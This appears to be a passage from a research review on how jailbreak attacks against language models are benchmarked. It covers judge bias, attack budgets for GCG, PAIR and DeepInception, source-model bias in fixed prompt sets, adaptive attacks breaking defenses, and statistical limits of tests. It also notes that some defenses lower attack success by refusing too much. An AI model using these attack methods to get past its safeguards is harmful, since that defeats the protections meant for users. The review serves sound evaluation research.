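Shaik and colleagues then tried other rules, such as counting ambiguous replies as harmful, counting them as safe or leaving them out. A model's best and worst ranks under the different rules differed by an average of 7.4 places with GPT-4o as the judge and 4.5 with the Llama judge. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short and obviously harmful requests, GPT-4o marked only 6% of the replies as ambiguous and ranks moved by less than one place on average.

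The way ambiguous replies are scored can change which model looks safer. Suppose one model gives 10 harmful replies, 80 ambiguous ones and 10 refusals, while another gives 30 harmful replies and 70 refusals. If a refusal earns one point and an ambiguous reply earns half a point, the first model scores 50% for safety and the second 70%. If an ambiguous reply also earns a full point, the first model scores 90% and the second still scores 70%. An ordinary ASR is equivalent to giving ambiguous replies a full point, because it counts only the attack's successes.

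Counting ambiguous replies as failed attacks biases the attack success rate (ASR) in favor of models that cannot answer. Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous labels were more common for garbled or irrelevant replies, so a model can look safe because it failed to understand the request. The bias is probably smaller for the most capable models, since on another test ambiguous labels were much rarer for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

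### Defenses trained against the attack that tests them

R2D2 is the best-known example of a defense that did especially well against the attack used to train it, GCG. HarmBench introduced R2D2 in early 2024 and correctly reported that it was more robust to GCG than any other defense at the time, but this protection did not carry over to TAP.

Beyer and colleagues describe this as a form of data leakage, meaning that information from a test has entered the training. Such a defense may also resist other attacks that aim for the usual prescribed openings, so adding more of these attacks to the test gives false reassurance. The bias always makes the defended model look safer than it would against an unfamiliar attack.

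A fixed search budget can add to the bias. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports that GCG could still break models trained against it, but often needed longer suffixes, more rounds or a handwritten starting text. A tester who used only the default settings could overestimate how robust these models are.

Some defenses also lower the ASR by refusing too much. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so a comparison that ignores harmless requests favors overcautious models. Testers also need to use the same setup for harmful and harmless requests. *AdversariaLLM* gives the example of a defense that is robust but overcautious with one system prompt, and less robust but more helpful with another. Combining the ASR from the first setup with the refusal rate from the second would make the model look both robust and helpful, although neither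 setup achieves both.

### The case for small datasets and imperfect judges

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. GCG takes so much computation that requiring thousands of requests would shut out many university researchers and slow everyone else. A small set is also enough to detect a large effect. If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests on one model and 15 of 50 on another, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

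A carefully chosen small set may even work for precise comparisons. Beyer and colleagues cite a study in which 100 questions closely reproduced models' scores on a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000. But that test has fixed correct answers and involves no attack, so harmful requests might need a larger sample. The argument doesn't support papers that pick a subset without explaining how.

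The argument for accepting imperfect judges is that language is ambiguous and no rule will classify every reply correctly. Paying people to label millions of replies would cost too much, and people also disagree with each other. Researchers keep improving automatic judges, and Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that they are the only practical way to test at this scale. Beyer and colleagues also note that image generation advanced quickly even though critics had found serious faults in its standard measures.

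These arguments are strongest when the error is noise or the difference between models is large. They are weaker for bias, because a judge that treats two models differently can create a 14-point gap between equally safe models. A field can still make progress if later studies correct such errors, but someone choosing between two models today may have only one published ranking.

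## How can models be compared fairly with generated attacks?

A fair test depends on what the tester wants to claim. One successful prompt shows that a model has a weakness. To claim that a model resists an attack, the tester has to run the attack on that model, and comparing models requires the same attack budget for each. To claim that one model is generally more robust than another, the tester needs a shared set of prompts from several source models, so that no single source determines the ranking.

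### Proving that a weakness exists

Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof". The choice of source model doesn't matter for this use, but the tester should read the reply and retry the prompt in case the judge made a mistake.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong this evidence is. If the whole procedure, including the repeat, has a 1% chance of reporting a harmful reply from a model that cannot produce one, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model can produce such a reply by up to 100. If harmful replies are rare, a test that finds none barely changes those odds, because it would probably miss them even if the model could produce them.

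### Running the attack on every model

A direct test should give the attack the same opportunity on each model. Beyer and colleagues recommend either fixing the effort budget and measuring how often the attack succeeds, or fixing the attack success rate (ASR) and measuring how much effort it takes to reach it.

One way to measure effort is to count replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B. Repeatedly rewriting the request succeeded 64% of the time, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded 32%. But rewriting could use up to 25 replies per request and DeepInception only one. When the researchers allowed both attacks five replies, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. They also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the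 whole reversal.

Counting replies ignores the cost of a search such as GCG's. *Risk Under Pressure* counts computation instead, in trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs), and plots the ASR against it. The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version that has extra safety training, called SafeRL, after at most ten rounds of each attack:

| Attack | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on SafeRL | TFLOPs to reach 50% on Qwen3-4B | TFLOPs to reach 50% on SafeRL |
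|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | never reached | 189 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31 | 45 |
| Handwritten templates | 86% | 83% | 21 | 25 |

SafeRL is more robust than the other model to PAIR but less robust to GCG, so anyone making a claim about either model's robustness has to name the attack. Ten rounds is a very short search for GCG, and the models' ranking might change after the usual 500.

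Measuring attacks by total computation makes large models look harder to attack, because each round takes more computation on a larger model. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% ASR on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the 500-million-parameter version. Each round takes roughly 14 times as much computation on the larger model, so most of the difference comes from its size. Total computation matters to an attacker with a limited budget, but a tester who wants to know how well the safety training works should also report the number of rounds.

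Repetition alone can produce successes, so the tester also needs a control that uses the plain requests and the same number of replies. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. A judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It counted no successes with one reply per request, but successes on half the requests with 100 replies each.

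An attack can suit some models better than others even when every model gets the same budget. Testers can reduce this difference by running several kinds of attack and by using the same rule to choose a prescribed opening that is natural for each model. The highest ASR from a shared list of attacks is a better lower bound on a model's vulnerability than the ASR from any single attack, provided testers check the judge's errors.

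### Pooling prompts from several sources

In the earlier three-model example, 100 of 1,000 prompts work on A, 100 work on B and 200 work on C, the weakest model. An obvious remedy for source bias is never to score a model on prompts selected with that model. If the tester builds one set from A's working prompts and another from B's, the results are:

| Tested model | Set built on A | Set built on B | Average |
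|---|---|---|---|
| A | left out | 40% | 40% |
| B | 40% | left out | 40% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 40% |

C is vulnerable to twice as many prompts as A or B, but all three models tie because each score still depends on the model's overlap with the source model.

Pooling works better here. Of the 1,000 prompts, 290 work on at least one of the three models. If the tester uses all 290, the ASRs are:

- A: 100/290 = 34%
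- B: 100/290 = 34%
- C: 200/290 = 69%

This restores the true ratio of 1:1:2. The pool leaves out only the 710 prompts that work on none of the models, so all three success rates rise by the same factor. The tester can build this pool only after running the same 1,000 prompts on all three models.

Real attacks do not supply a common pool. GCG writes different suffixes for each source model, and nobody knows how many other suffixes would have worked. The tester has to decide how many prompts to take from each source, and this choice affects the scores. Suppose that they take 100 working prompts from each model, which means all of A's, all of B's and a random half of C's. On average, the combined set of 300 would give:

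- A: (100 + 40 + 15)/300 = 52%
- B: (40 + 100 + 25)/300 = 55%
- C: (30 + 50 + 100)/300 = 60%

C still looks weakest, but most of the gap has disappeared, and B now looks slightly weaker than A. Using several sources reduces the influence of each one without removing the bias. Building the set on models outside the comparison is safer.

### Jailbreak Distillation

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built a fixed test set in this way. They used four small open models, which they call development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. Their main method has four steps:

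1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Run four attacks using the development models to produce a large collection of prompts.
3. Try each prompt on all four development models and count how many it works on.
4. Keep the 500 prompts that work on the most models, breaking ties at random.

All four attacks produce readable text, and GCG is not among them, so the results may not hold for GCG suffixes.

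On ten models that were not used to build the set, the chosen prompts had an average ASR of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for a random 500 from the same collection. But the random prompts were better at telling the models apart. Zhang and colleagues counted two models as separated if the 95% confidence intervals for their ASRs did not overlap. The random set separated 39 of the 45 pairs of models, and the chosen set separated 32. The scores can't differ much when almost every prompt works on almost every model.

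Another selection rule takes the best prompts for each request in turn. It separated 38 pairs, with an average ASR of 73.3%. A tester who mainly wants to rank models should probably prefer this rule to the one that finds the most harmful replies.

Zhang and colleagues tested for bias against the families of the development models by removing one family at a time and rebuilding the set. Removing both Llama models lowered the ASR on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B from 93.8% to 93.6% and left its rank unchanged. Removing Gemma 2 9B lowered the ASR on Gemma 2 27B from 90.2% to 88.6% and changed its rank by one place. Two other relatives of the development models kept their ranks.

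The ASR fell slightly on all four relatives, as expected if the original set had penalized them. But no rate fell by more than 1.6 points, about the sampling error with 500 prompts. Three of the four also started above 90%, where a ceiling effect could hide some of the bias.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether changes to the method altered the ranking of the ten models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

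| Change to the method | Tau with the original ranking | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 1,000 prompts instead of 500 | 0.956 | 1 of 45 |
| Remove the Gemma model | 0.911 | 2 of 45 |
| Remove the OLMo model | 0.911 | 2 of 45 |
| Remove both Llama models | 0.867 | 3 of 45 |
| Build a new set with none of the original prompts | 0.822 | 4 of 45 |

The first result is the least informative, because the larger set probably contains most of the original 500 prompts. The last result comes from a stricter test, and the two rankings still agree on 41 of 45 pairs. These rankings are much more stable than the ones Phang and colleagues got when they changed the filter model, although the two studies used very different tests.

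A stable ranking can still be wrong. The new set contained none of the original prompts, but it used the same requests, attacks and development models, so any bias from these would affect both rankings. Choosing prompts that work on several development models may also make a model unlike any of them look safer than it is. In the three-model example, C looked safest on the prompts that worked on both A and B.

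### Checking for bias with uninvolved models

Another check compares the models that helped build a test with models that did not. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoBaxBuilder* for tests of whether AI-written software is secure. GPT-5 wrote 40 programming tasks, along with tests that try to exploit flaws in the resulting programs. It refined the tests using trial solutions from four models, including itself. The researchers then built 40 more tasks with Gemini 3 Pro in charge and an entirely different group of models. Six control models took no part in building either set.

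One set might be harder than the other, so von Arx and colleagues fitted a line to the control models' scores to predict a model's score on one set from its score on the other. If helping to build a set raised or lowered a model's score on it, that model's scores would be off the line. For example, if the controls scored 5 points lower on the second set and a builder of the first scored 15 points lower, the extra 10-point drop would suggest that the builder had an advantage on its own set.

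They found no significant systematic bias of this kind. The models also ranked similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for writing working programs and 0.91 for writing programs that were also secure.

The check could still have missed some bias, because the groups were small and every control model had a relative among the builders. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a control and Claude 4 Sonnet was a builder. A bias that affected a whole family could therefore have shifted the line. GCG prompts would probably show more bias than these tasks. A tester could check them the same way, by building suffixes on two separate groups of source models and adding controls from unrelated families.

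### Fixed sets or adaptive tests?

Fixed sets are easy to reuse and give every model the same prompts, whereas fresh attacks on each model often use different amounts of computation. Zhang and colleagues see this as the main reason to build fixed sets, but say the sets do not replace adversarial testing.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied known attack techniques to 264 harmful requests and tested eight open models with and without the attacks. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a known attack.

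Fixed sets also become less useful over time, because developers can train their models on published attacks. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 published attack methods, tested on 12 Llama and GPT models, generally succeeded less often on the newer models. The researchers attribute this to better safety training, but training on the published attacks could produce the same pattern without making the models robust to new attacks.

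Adaptive tests, which adjust the attack to the model or defense, find weaknesses that fixed prompts miss. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while adaptive searches succeeded far more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 recent defenses, with success rates above 90% for most. The developers of most of these defenses had originally reported rates near zero.

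However, Nasr and colleagues warn that their results may not be comparable across defenses, because they followed each defense's original test procedure. Adaptive testing has this problem in general, because if skilled testers spend a month on one model and a day on another, the attack success rates partly measure the testers' effort.

In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) propose testing the security of AI agents with both a stable set of tasks and a regularly refreshed one. The stable set allows comparisons over time, and the refreshed set keeps up with new attacks. They note that researchers used some datasets for detecting computer intrusions for over a decade, although these had become obsolete within two years. They also warn that a model generating new tests may share biases with the models it tests, and recommend using a varied group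 of models to limit this.

The same combination makes sense for chatbots. Testers can rank models on a fixed set of prompts from many sources, then attack each model adaptively to see how far the fixed set understates its weaknesses. If a model does well on the fixed set but an adaptive attack breaks it easily, the fixed result is not good evidence that the model is safe. Each time testers refresh the set, they can run a few older models on both versions to see how much the difficulty has changed.

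### What a test report should disclose

Readers can check for the main biases only if the testers report:

- the source models, and any tested models related to them;
- the number of searches, and how the testers chose which prompts to keep;
- the prescribed openings, chat templates, system prompts and precision of the weights;
- the computation used for the search, the number of replies per request and the rule for counting a success;
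- the success rate of the plain requests with the same number of replies;
- the judge's errors on each tested model;
- how often each model refuses harmless requests;
- the exact number of successes and trials, with a confidence interval.

For a new attack or defense, Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and correcting for large differences. When there is one reply per request, rearranging the earlier formula for the expected ASR gives a simple correction:

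corrected ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In their example, two equally safe models have measured ASRs of 46% and 60%, and the correction gives 50% for both. The correction is less exact in practice because 100 checked replies give only rough estimates of the judge's error rates.

Publishing every detail of a test can make it less useful. Maple and colleagues let only authorized reviewers see their prompts and which attacks they used, so that developers cannot train on them and attackers cannot copy them. Maple and colleagues also withhold each model's results for individual types of harm until they can give margins of error. Testers who use gradient-based attacks could keep the prompts secret but name the source models, so that readers could check whether a low-ranked model is related to one of them.

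### What a limited test can prove

A test with no successes does not show that the attack never works. The 95% upper limit on the success rate p is the value at which n independent prompts would all fail 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 520 prompts, Kaur calculates a limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that gives harmful replies to 1 prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of completing the test without giving any.

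Comparing two models takes far more data. If one model gives harmful replies 1% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many public test sets contain only a few hundred prompts.

These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but prompts that share a template or a suffix tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by:

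design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. If a tester tries one universal GCG suffix on 520 requests, all 520 results depend on how well a single search happened to go. Running more searches may then help more than adding requests.

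Kaur counts an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. A failed campaign is stronger evidence of robustness when the method breaks weak models much more often than robust ones. If it breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of robust ones, a failure divides the odds that the model is weak by nine, but by only 1.5 if it breaks 85% of robust ones. Testers can partly measure this difference by running the same attack on a model known to be weak. If the attack often fails there too, its failure on another model is little evidence of that model's robustness.

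An upper limit also applies only to prompts like those tested. If 520 prompts built independently on Vicuna all fail on another model, the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.6% of such prompts work on it. That result puts no limit on how often GCG would succeed if the tester ran it directly on that model.
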